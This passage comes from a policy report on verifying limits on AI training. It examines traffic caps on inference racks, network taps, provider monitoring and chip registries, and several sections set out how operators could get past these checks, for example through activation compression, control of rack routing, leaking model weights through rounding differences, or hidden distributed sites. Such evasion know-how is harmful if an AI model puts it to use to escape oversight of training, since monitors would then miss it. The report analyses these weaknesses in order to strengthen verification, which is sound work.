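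In such a run, most machines never send a gradient. An inference worker receives copies of the model and returns text. With the running example's model, each new version would be a 140 GB download, and a rack of 72 chips would send back at most about 1.4 MB/s of tokens. The outgoing traffic would be the same as a commercial chatbot's, because in both cases the chips generate text.

Repeated downloads provide some evidence. A worker that received a new version every hour would average 39 MB/s, far above either of Sarbakysh and Moskvin's thresholds. But an ordinary AI service also installs new versions of its models, and how often reinforcement learning needs them depends on how well it works with answers from an outdated version. Under a hard cap of 1 MB/s, each download would take 39 hours. No published test shows how much this delay would slow learning or harm the result.

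The gradients might not cross a monitored boundary either. If the updates need only a small share of the computation, one well-connected group of chips may be able to compute them all. If generating answers takes 90% of a run's computation, for example, a cap designed to permit inference would not affect that 90%, and would affect the other 10% only if the training workers were in different groups.

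Scher and Thiergart warned of a version of this problem in 2024. They wrote that generating high-quality training data could one day account for most of the cost of training, and that interconnect limits would not prevent it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list reinforcement learning among the worst cases that researchers should examine next.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces traffic by leaving a finished model's parameters unchanged and training only a small correction to them. For each large table of parameters, the correction is the product of two narrow tables. Unlike PowerSGD, which compresses a full gradient, LoRA never computes gradients for most of the parameters.

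A rank-16 LoRA correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 table of numbers has 131,072 trainable numbers, 1/128 of the 16.8 million in the full table. If the same ratio applied to the whole model in the running example, workers would exchange about 1.1 GB per step instead of 140 GB. With ordinary synchronization every 10 seconds, that is 109 MB/s, still more than a hundred times the 1 MB/s threshold.

LoRA is therefore easy to detect when several workers synchronize at every step. But LoRA jobs use less memory and usually much less data than pretraining, so many of them don't need several workers. They fit inside one group of chips and send no gradients out of it, so an interconnect limit doesn't affect them.

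This matters less if an agreement covers only large training runs. Ansari cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining, so most LoRA jobs would fall below any threshold meant for frontier models. Using LoRA for pretraining would be more troubling. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether it could produce a dangerous model.

### What a rule could cover

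An interconnect limit can help enforce a rule against pretraining large models across several groups of chips, provided that the monitor controls the measurements and revises the threshold as methods improve. It cannot by itself enforce a rule against all training. Missing a small LoRA job may be acceptable, but reinforcement learning can use a lot of computation and make a model significantly more capable.

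A broader rule would need other evidence. Scher and Thiergart propose giving inspectors temporary access to a site's code so they can record how its chips behave during approved work, including their power use and data flow. Later measurements would have to match one of those records. This could reveal chips that compute gradients inside a sealed group, but it would also let foreign inspectors see valuable secrets. Another proposal would limit memory as well as traffic.

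Neither measure would identify the inference workers in a run like INTELLECT-2. Their chips are performing inference, and the work is part of training only because another machine later uses the answers to update a model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe network taps as a more involved alternative. A monitor could use them to record the questions and answers, then rerun some of them on a trusted cluster. That would confirm which model produced the text, but the monitor would still have to find out where the text went.

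## A proposal to cap traffic into inference racks

An interconnect limit can rely on memory as well as bandwidth. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design brief from a company that sells verification technology, describes racks of chips that can run the largest permitted model but cannot efficiently train a larger one. In its main example, the permitted model has 6 trillion parameters, which is Lucid's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable, and the forbidden model has 60 trillion. Lucid estimates that training the larger model on these racks would take at least 350 times as long as on unrestricted ones.

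### Racks that only answer requests

The design places four restrictions on a declared site:

1. The owner groups the chips into racks with just enough memory to run the permitted model. Lucid's example is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, with 13.5 TB of fast memory on the chips and 17 TB of slower memory beside them.
2. A device on each rack's outside link caps traffic at 1 gigabit per second (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute.
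3. A router sends each request to a randomly chosen rack in a group of at least 100. Racks cannot contact each other directly, and users cannot choose a rack.
4. Inspectors look inside the machines for undeclared network hardware, especially wireless. Cameras, sealed enclosures and random visits guard against later changes. The owner must also declare local storage, because extra storage would weaken the memory limit.

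The racks only answer requests. If a model needs to search the web or run code, software outside the rack does so and sends the result back as a new request. Lucid considers this restriction the heaviest burden on developers, who would have to move debugging, experiments and most fine-tuning to other machines. An agreement would then need another way to monitor those machines.

Random routing also increases the computation needed for inference. Normally, a conversation can return to the same chips, which keep their earlier work in memory. Under this design, a new rack has to process the whole conversation each time, so if an agent uses a tool 100 times, the racks would process its growing history 100 times. Lucid counts the repeated text in its bandwidth estimate but does not estimate the extra computation.

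### Deriving the cap

Lucid bases the cap on the most traffic a fully loaded rack could need. It assumes that the permitted model uses 400 billion of its parameters for each token. Reading one token takes about two operations for each of these parameters, or 8 × 10^11 in total. At half its theoretical speed, a rack performs 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second, so it can read at most 450,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, that is 1.8 MB/s of text. Lucid triples this to allow for encryption and formatting, which gives 5 to 6 MB/s.

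Images take up 50 to 150 bytes per token the model reads, so a rack that handles many images could receive 30 to 60 MB/s. The cap of 125 MB/s is about twice the top of that range.

Output is slower, at about 100,000 tokens per second, and Lucid expects only 1 to 2 MB/s of text. That estimate is probably too low for chatbots that display their answers word by word. Cankaya calculates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a common format for streaming them takes about 250 bytes per token, nearly all of it repeated labels. At that size, the rack would send 25 MB/s, which is still only a fifth of the cap.

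The cap is nearly 90 times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate for a rack doing inference, so it leaves plenty of room for legitimate traffic. It is also 1,000 times the cap that Scher and Thiergart proposed, which makes loading a model practical. At one byte per parameter, the permitted model would load in about 13 hours, compared with about a year and a half under their cap. But several low-communication training methods average less than 125 MB/s, so this cap would not stop them by itself.

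### The memory argument

DiLoCo assumes that each worker holds the whole model. Lucid's racks are too small to hold a model much larger than the permitted one.

For inference, the permitted model needs 6 TB at one byte per parameter, which leaves about 7 TB of a rack's fast memory for conversations in progress. Training also has to store gradients and the optimizer's running averages. Lucid assumes that training takes 8 bytes per parameter with an unusually memory-efficient method and 16 with a conventional one. Training a 60-trillion-parameter model would need 480 to 960 TB, which is the fast memory of 36 to 71 racks. Even with the slower memory included, the memory-efficient method would fill 16 racks.

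One DiLoCo worker would therefore have to span at least 16 racks. A long synchronization interval would reduce traffic between workers, but each worker's inner steps would still send data between its racks through the capped links. In one common method, each rack stores a share of the parameters and fetches the rest when it needs them. Lucid calculates that each rack would have to receive 120 TB per step, which would take 11 days under the cap, while the computing would take about 9 seconds.

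Many other methods depend on the same assumption. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note that recent decentralized methods still train the entire model on each node, and they propose a way to save memory.

### Pipelines across slow links

The main challenge to the memory argument is pipeline parallelism, which splits a model into stages so that no machine has to hold all of it. Developers normally use it over fast connections, but *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can work over ordinary cloud networks.

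In SWARM, several machines hold copies of each stage. Each portion of a batch takes its own route through the stages, and faster machines receive more work. If a machine fails, its data goes to another machine holding the same stage. Ryabinin and colleagues trained a language model this way for about four weeks on 400 low-end chips, with network links below 200 megabits per second. The model had 1 billion parameters but reused them across layers, so training it took about as much computation as training a 13-billion-parameter model. It learned about as well as it did in ordinary training on 128 much faster chips.

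Pluralis Research, which developed Agora, has since used this approach for larger models. The table shows figures from *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) and *What is Agora?* (Pluralis), along with those for Agora's main run and Macrocosmos's Orion-100B.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36 billion tokens |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens |
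| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion tokens |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62 billion tokens |

The largest of these models is 600 times smaller than Lucid's forbidden model, and the one trained on the most text is about 7,000 times smaller.

Pipelines cannot postpone communication as DiLoCo does, because no machine has a complete model to train by itself. If one machine holds layers 1 to 10 and another holds layers 11 to 20, the second cannot process a token until it receives the output of layer 10, and the first cannot compute its weight gradients for that token until the second sends a gradient back. Every token therefore requires sending activations across the link and gradients of the same size back.

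Snewin gives an example for a 7.5-billion-parameter model. At each boundary between stages, the activations for about 4,000 tokens total 67 MB and take 5 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. If each of the 32 layers were its own stage, one forward pass would take about 3 minutes.

### Compressing activations

Activations are harder to compress than gradients. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) explain that activations contain less redundancy and that errors build up as data passes through the layers. Error feedback also helps little, because the next stage needs the activations immediately.

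Subspace networks change the model so that its activations can be compressed. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token. In these networks, every layer's output has to be a mixture of the same small set of patterns. The sender subtracts the parts of the list that the receiver can work out from the token and its position, then sends only the amount of each pattern. The receiver uses these amounts to rebuild the original list exactly. In Pluralis-8B, this shortened each list from 5,120 numbers to about 51, a 100-fold reduction.

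Ramasinghe and colleagues report that this compression did not harm training, including in a test with an 8-billion-parameter model spread over four regions. *ResBM* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that every method tested, including its own, raised the training loss at compression factors of 100 and 128. For subspace networks, the gap in loss grew during training in experiments with 2 and 3.5 billion parameters. Macrocosmos, which developed ResBM, competes with Pluralis, so each has a reason to prefer its own method. The increase in loss for a very large model after a long run is still unknown.

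Larger models also make pipelines more efficient. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the activations sent per token but about quadruples the arithmetic, so the chips spend more time computing for every byte they send. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the "square-cube law". On links of 500 megabits per second, their chips were busy 18% of the time with a small model's layers and 82% with layers the size of GPT-3's.

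### Random routing and the slowdown formula

A machine in SWARM can send its activations to any machine that holds the next stage. Under Lucid's design, the router chooses the destination at random, so most activations would go to a rack that holds the wrong stage.

The chance of reaching a suitable rack equals the share of the model's parameters, gradients and optimizer state that one rack can hold. A rack with 30.5 TB of memory can hold about 1/16 of the 480 TB total, so the sender would need about 16 attempts on average. Each failed attempt would use up another rack's capped capacity. Dividing the model into more stages does not help, because each rack still holds the same share.

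Lucid combines this with the cap in a formula for the minimum slowdown:

I ≥ τ₀ × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β)

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| I | Slowdown compared with the same racks without restrictions | The result |
| τ₀ | Tokens per second that one unrestricted rack can train on | 12,000 |
| S | Number of stages | 16 |
| b | Bytes sent per token at each crossing | 32,768 |
| f | Share of racks that hold the right stage | 1/16 |
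| β | The cap, in bytes per second | 125 million |

The 16 stages have 15 boundaries between them, and each token's activations and gradients each cross every boundary once. The value of b assumes a model in which each layer outputs 16,384 two-byte numbers per token.

To train at full speed, each rack would need to receive 12,000 × 30 × 32,768 bytes, or about 11.8 GB, of useful data per second. The cap allows 125 MB/s, and only a sixteenth of that, 7.8 MB/s, is useful, so the run would be about 1,500 times slower. If the operator could compress the activations fourfold, it would be about 370 times slower. Without the slower memory, the model would need 36 stages, and the run would be about 7,800 times slower, or 1,960 times with compression.

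Lucid applies the low estimate to a run on 40 trillion tokens, which would take 440 unrestricted racks about three months. At a slowdown of 370, the same run would occupy 10,000 racks for about four years and use $50 billion to $100 billion worth of chip time.

### Weak points in the estimate

The estimates come from an appendix that Anthropic's Claude Fable generated. The main calculation is correct for the stated inputs, but the appendix contains errors. For example, it describes gradient exchanges, the traffic that DiLoCo reduces, as "already smallest", but the preceding section estimates that they would slow ordinary training by a factor of 2,900 and activations by only 220. This doesn't change the result, because the formula leaves out gradient exchanges. The brief also gives 350 as its lower bound, although its appendix goes down to 140 if the operator could compress activations by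 a factor of eight and use an unusually narrow model.

The assumption about compression matters much more. Lucid treats eightfold compression as speculative and doesn't consider subspace networks or ResBM. But Pluralis-8B compressed its activations by a factor of 100, and Orion-100B by a factor of 64. The slowdown is proportional to the number of bytes sent, so if 100-fold compression worked for a 60-trillion-parameter model, the estimated slowdown would fall from a factor of 1,500 to about 15. The run would still be expensive, but within reach of a wealthy government.

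The slowdown would probably be larger than that. No one has tested such compression on a model near this size, and it may harm the model. Lucid also assumes that communication overlaps perfectly with computing and that no machine ever fails. The cap, about 14 megabits per second per chip, is already low for these runs. Avraham and colleagues estimate that a machine in Pluralis-8B, which usually had one consumer chip, could need up to 113 megabits per second.

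A monitor could also respond by lowering the cap, since halving the cap doubles the slowdown. Text requests need only 5 to 6 MB/s, so an agreement that kept images off most racks could lower the cap about tenfold. Software outside the racks would then have to add the bulky formatting to the answers.

Random routing accounts for a factor of 16 in the estimated slowdown, but it has to be administered properly. Lucid regards improper administration as the most important remaining risk, and recommends that auditors control which racks belong to which router and reshuffle them periodically. If the operator made those assignments, the slowdown could drop to a factor of between 90 and 220 without compression, or about 25 with it.

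Lucid has not built or tested the system, and no one has tried to defeat it. The company plans a prototype and an adversarial test at a partner's cluster. Lucid's own test site has one cabinet and no fast training network, according to Lucid Computing's *AI Infra Field Guide*. Prototypes of the traffic cap and the router could run there, but measuring the slowdown would require many full racks.

### What the design leaves out

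Lucid applies its estimate only to the pretraining of models larger than the permitted one. It excludes training that fits within a single rack, including pretraining small models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The protection is also weaker for models only slightly above the permitted size. At twice that size, each rack could hold a much larger share of the model than it could of a far larger one, and random routing would cause fewer failed deliveries.

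The design suits an agreement that freezes the size of models better than one that freezes their abilities, because improved algorithms and further training can make a model more capable without adding parameters. The agreement would also have to cover new hardware, since later racks with more memory could hold larger models.

### Recording traffic for later recomputation

Instead of restricting traffic, a monitor could use network taps, the alternative that Sarbakysh and Moskvin mentioned. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a detailed version:

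1. Taps on every link between the data center and the outside world compute a hash of each message, a short code that would change if anyone altered the message.
2. The monitor receives only the hashes and the times. The owner keeps the original data.
3. Later, the monitor picks some of the hashes and asks for the matching data.
4. The owner supplies it to a secure cluster, which runs the declared model on the recorded requests and checks that it produces the recorded answers.

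Lucid acknowledges that a system based on network taps would give stronger guarantees than its own design, which it presents as a first phase. A taps-based system does not depend on the size of the model or on an assumption about how well activations compress. An owner who trained a small model in secret would still have to get it out of the building, and the outgoing data would not match any declared work. However, taps at the edge of a site do not observe the training itself, and detecting that would require evidence from inside the site, such as taps on internal links or a comparison of the declared work with the computing power used.

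The hardware for external taps is cheap. Cankaya estimates that 256 chips doing inference send about 0.77 gigabits per second, which is slow enough for standard equipment to handle. The taps would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's cost. Internal taps would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%, and the copper wires inside racks like Lucid's are especially hard to tap.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle, because recomputation requires access to the model and to users' conversations, which a traffic cap does not. Rival governments would have to agree on a cluster that can handle a company's most valuable model without leaking it to the monitor. They would also have to trust the taps. Cankaya and colleagues address this by splitting the light in the optical fibers, so that each side can see what the other's equipment sends but can't change it.

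Recomputation also requires results to be repeatable. Chips can round numbers differently when they perform the same operations in a different order, so a rerun may not match exactly even if the owner has hidden nothing. If the monitor tolerates small differences, an owner could hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could hide 0.1 bits per token this way, enough in the worst case for a site with 200,000 chips to leak a 1 TB model in under three days. DeepSeek has published software that makes results exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed, but developers would have to adopt it or something similar.

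Both designs also need inspectors to rule out hidden connections. Recording is no better tested in practice than Lucid's cap. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second.

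## Undeclared sites connected by the public internet

Traffic caps, memory limits and network taps all require inspectors to enter a site and attach equipment, which they can't do at a data center that its owner never registered. The organizers of INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B openly trained models across several sites over the public internet. If a developer did the same at unregistered sites, the only network evidence would be in internet providers' records. Providers don't know which buildings contain AI chips, and they carry the traffic of millions of other customers.

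### The base-rate problem

A provider could use a detector that raises an alarm when a connection resembles training, for example because it carries large two-way transfers at regular intervals. Even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms, because almost no connections carry training traffic. The share that do is the base rate. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Training sites | All other customers |
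|---|---|---|
| Connections | 20 | 9,999,980 |
| Share that set off the alarm each day | 95% | 0.1% |
| Alarms per day | 19 | About 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in 530 is real. A team that could investigate 50 alarms a day would need 200 days to work through the alarms from a single day. In general,

share of alarms that are real = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (here 2 in a million), d the share of training connections that the detector catches, and f the false-alarm rate. When b is this small, f matters much more than d. Raising d to 100% would add one true alarm a day, while halving f would remove 5,000 false ones. For half of all alarms to be real, f would have to fall from one in a thousand to about two in a million.

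*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. Its example is a small office whose computers produce a million log entries a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. If the software flagged all 20 and one in 100,000 of the harmless entries, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it flagged one in 1,000 of the harmless entries, only 2% would be real, and Axelsson predicted that staff would start ignoring the alarms.

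Later measurements support this. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a study of a working security center that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about 2 to 13, were successful attacks. Another 49% correctly matched a detection rule but had a legitimate business explanation. Alarms for AI training would probably have the same problem. Scheduled backups and database copies are large, regular transfers, so measuring them more precisely would not stop them from triggering alarms.

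The false-alarm rate in the example may also be too low. *BARS* (2026), a paper on reducing false alarms in network security, uses a rate of 1% as its illustration. At that rate, a network of this size would produce 100,000 false alarms a day.

Watching for longer helps only if the errors vary from day to day. If errors on different days were independent, requiring alarms on two consecutive days would leave about 18 true alarms and 10 false ones. But a nightly backup that resembles training one night will probably resemble it the next.

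Narrowing the search beforehand is more promising. If sales records showed that AI chips might have gone to 10,000 of the ten million addresses, including all 20 training sites, the same detector would raise 19 true alarms and about 10 false ones in a day. Providers' records could therefore help confirm suspicions about particular addresses, even though they are a poor way to search all ten million.

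### Distributed and decentralized training

A first suspicion might come from different sources depending on who runs the training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates chips at several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, a community contributes the chips without a central organization in charge. The paper's example is INTELLECT-1, although Prime Intellect approved its participants. The paper acknowledges that no training network had yet become fully decentralized.

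One risk is compute structuring, in which a developer divides a large training run into smaller jobs at different cloud companies so that no single job exceeds a legal threshold. Each company can record how much data a customer's chips exchange and with which addresses, but the companies would struggle to recognize the jobs as parts of one run unless they shared their records.

Distributed and decentralized training pose different other risks. Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training to help the leading AI companies get around electricity shortages and strengthen their position. Decentralized training could instead spread advanced capabilities to many more people, including owners of consumer chips. It could also make a run impossible to stop, because machines in a peer-to-peer network can reorganize and continue when some drop out. Kryś and colleagues see benefits too, such as learning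 from private data without collecting it in one place and making AI less dependent on a few companies. They take no position on whether decentralization is good overall.

An open volunteer network like Covenant-72B's should be fairly easy to find, because it has to advertise for participants and a monitor can join it, but stopping it may be much harder. A secret run with a single owner should be harder to find but easier to stop, because a government that finds it can hold the owner responsible.

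### Rahman's ratings

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes from a simulation that training spread across small unregistered sites could exceed the compute thresholds in existing and proposed rules, and that monitoring by internet providers would do little to reveal it. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have proposed an international limit on AI training.

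Rahman also rates six countermeasures by how well they would work against governments and against everyone else. The last column gives the burden on people who are not training models in secret.

| Countermeasure | Against non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme |
| Traffic monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |
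| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration threshold based on memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

Rahman recommends the last four measures. The ratings are judgments rather than simulation results, and they assume that the measure is in effect. The first row's rating therefore reflects only that slow connections would hinder training. Rahman considers this measure politically unacceptable because a government would also have to slow connections for ordinary households and businesses.

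Traffic monitoring gets the lowest rating because most internet traffic is encrypted and the volume of training traffic would not stand out. Rahman says that more research is needed on whether any detection method could work, and cites no test on a provider's records. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, lists provider monitoring as a possible response to distributed training but warns that a competent adversary might defeat it.

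Rahman points out that a regulator who finds a suspicious site may be unable to show that it belongs to a training run. The recommended measures, which target chips and the people who handle them, can remove the need for that proof. If the law requires owners to register large groups of chips, an unregistered group is already a violation, and an inspector can establish that by counting the chips.

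### Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry records who owns each AI chip and when a chip changes hands or goes out of use. According to Rahman, a registry is more useful against low-communication training because such training is less efficient than training in one place. The owner needs more chips for the same result and so has more chips to keep out of the registry.

A location check tests whether a registered chip is where the registry says it is:

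1. A server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable number.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and returns it immediately.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sent its request, the signal has made a round trip of at most 2,000 km, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Measuring from several servers narrows the area further.

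TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* cites an estimate by Tim Fist, a former engineer, that this method can locate a chip to within a country. That is precise enough to show that a chip has left the country where its owner registered it, but not to direct inspectors to a building. Rahman's expectation that regulators could track down individual sites this way therefore looks optimistic for large countries. Missing replies may be a better clue, because a regulator would notice if thousands of chips stopped responding.

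Experts disagree about whether existing chips could do this. Rahman writes that current hardware lacks the necessary mechanisms, and that manufacturers cannot add them later unless the chips already have suitable firmware. Bill Foster, a US congressman who once designed chips, told Reuters that Nvidia had already built much of the technology into its products, and independent experts agreed.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Foster, Nvidia representatives privately said the company could implement chip tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

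The dispute concerns the Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in November 2026 as part of the annual defense bill. The act would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to prohibited destinations. Options include location signals, inspections and company statements. Because the act covers only chips outside the United States, it would not create the general registry that Rahman has in mind.

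### Chips that are already missing

Millions of AI chips would already be in use when a new registry began. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Using this data, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving roughly a million that a government could not account for.

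Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites. Smuggled chips are even harder to locate because, as Barnett notes, they may not appear in financial or supply-chain records.

Tracking new chips is easier because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data center. If that worked, a government would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

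Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared sites to be the first part of verification to fail if dangerous models come to need less computing power. Satellite images reliably reveal data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller sites are harder to identify because their cooling equipment resembles that of ordinary commercial buildings and their electricity use is less unusual. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study using public data, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

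### Counting memory as well as compute

Existing and proposed rules define a large group of chips by its computing power. The strictest proposal, from researchers at MIRI, would require registration of any group more powerful than 16 H100s. Rahman objects that a definition based on computing power ignores memory, which limits the size of the model a DiLoCo worker can train.

Rahman proposes requiring registration for any group of chips that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory (1,280 GB). To stay below this threshold, an owner would have to train a smaller model or split the model among several sites that exchange activations over the internet. Rahman estimates that a secret run would need about five times as many sites to reach the same quality.

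The proposal gets only a medium rating because it makes secret training harder but doesn't prevent it. It mainly helps by making the other measures more effective, since every additional site needs equipment and staff. Barnett also suggests a memory limit as a first response. If that were not enough, governments could lower the size at which registration begins, but they would then have to monitor many more owners.

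The burden may be greater than Rahman's "low" rating suggests. Rahman says that standard eight-chip servers have 640 GB of memory, well below the threshold. Eight of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips have about 1,500 GB and the computing power of about 18 H100s, so a single group of eight would exceed both the memory and computing thresholds. If the thresholds stayed the same, many ordinary businesses would eventually have to register.

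### Whistleblowers

Rahman rates whistleblower programs high against non-state actors because distributed training takes many people. People have to buy, install and repair the equipment at every site, and any of them could report the operation.

The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of sites. If each site had a hypothetical, independent 1% chance of being exposed by an employee in a given year, an owner with 300 sites would face a 95% chance that at least one would be exposed. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a careful organization would reduce the risk at all its sites at once. Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that a smaller site employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces, so the number of potential witnesses depends on the total staff as well as the number of sites.

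A whistleblower program needs no new hardware and can start immediately. Rahman would model it on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which protects people who report financial crimes and pays them 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman suggests extending the idea to unauthorized training.

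The rating falls to low against states. One country's program cannot easily reach people who work on another government's secret project.

### Inspections and financial records

Short-notice inspections, also called challenge inspections, let a monitor visit a suspected site. The United States and Russia allowed each other up to 18 inspections of nuclear facilities a year under an arms control treaty that took effect in 2011. Rahman considers inspections especially useful against distributed training because equipment and records at one site may help the monitor find others. However, a run that uses Decoupled DiLoCo could continue after losing a site, so Rahman recommends coordinated inspections of all the suspected sites.

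In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has read the bill but claims no legal expertise, criticizes the version that a House committee approved in March for requiring only "periodic" audits. Rehman argues that inspections must be a surprise, either random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

Inspectors also need to know where to go, and they could use financial records to find out. Rahman expects regulators to notice large purchases of AI hardware by private companies in market economies. Banks already look for customers who split a large payment into small ones to avoid reporting rules, and regulators could look for the same pattern in chip purchases. Rahman does not rate financial records separately. These records would probably be much weaker evidence against a government, which can pay from a secret budget.

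### How many actors could do it

Some researchers think that few organizations could train a frontier model in secret. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer that only about a dozen companies own data centers with enough computing power, even if they combine several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and companies that rent out chips already know which customers use many of them. Kryś and colleagues agree that low-communication methods change how developers can use chips but do not reduce the number they need.

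Transformer also argued that secret sites would need large amounts of new fiber between them, which would be easy to notice. Covenant-72B weakens that argument because its workers needed only existing internet connections.

Volunteers would struggle to match the largest companies. Epoch AI's comparison is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak rate, the network could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is similar to the number used to train GPT-4, but about 1/25 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Kryś and colleagues caution that Folding@home's computing power would not translate directly into AI training, so even this comparison is generous to volunteers.

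Efficiency also falls as the number of workers grows. In most of Rahman's simulated runs, the largest loss comes from averaging the work of many separate copies of the model. This loss leaves between 15% and 90% of the useful computation, depending on the run.

Those estimates require a lot of extrapolation. Rahman based the main efficiency formulas on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 workers, then applied them to models up to 300 times larger and groups with up to 250 times as many workers. The true efficiency losses could be larger or smaller. Covenant-72B compressed its messages far more than Rahman had assumed possible, so Rahman revised the simulation to be more favorable to distributed training. But the simulation also assumes that the owner has enough fresh text for even the largest runs and is willing to keep training for up to two years, despite the growing risk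 of discovery. Rahman considers the general conclusion sound but the exact figures very uncertain for runs above 10^26 operations.

The shortage of capable actors may not last. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest of those rates, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years, far fewer than satellites can reliably detect.

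States are already the harder problem because some can afford the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think hiding the largest would be difficult. Barnett adds that governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centers.

Rahman rates no countermeasure above medium against a state, but expects a combination of them to make secret training detectable again. The combination would work best if the measures failed independently, so that an owner who evaded one still risked being caught by another. A government may be able to weaken several at once, because it can falsify its own registry, silence its employees, control its banks and turn inspectors away.
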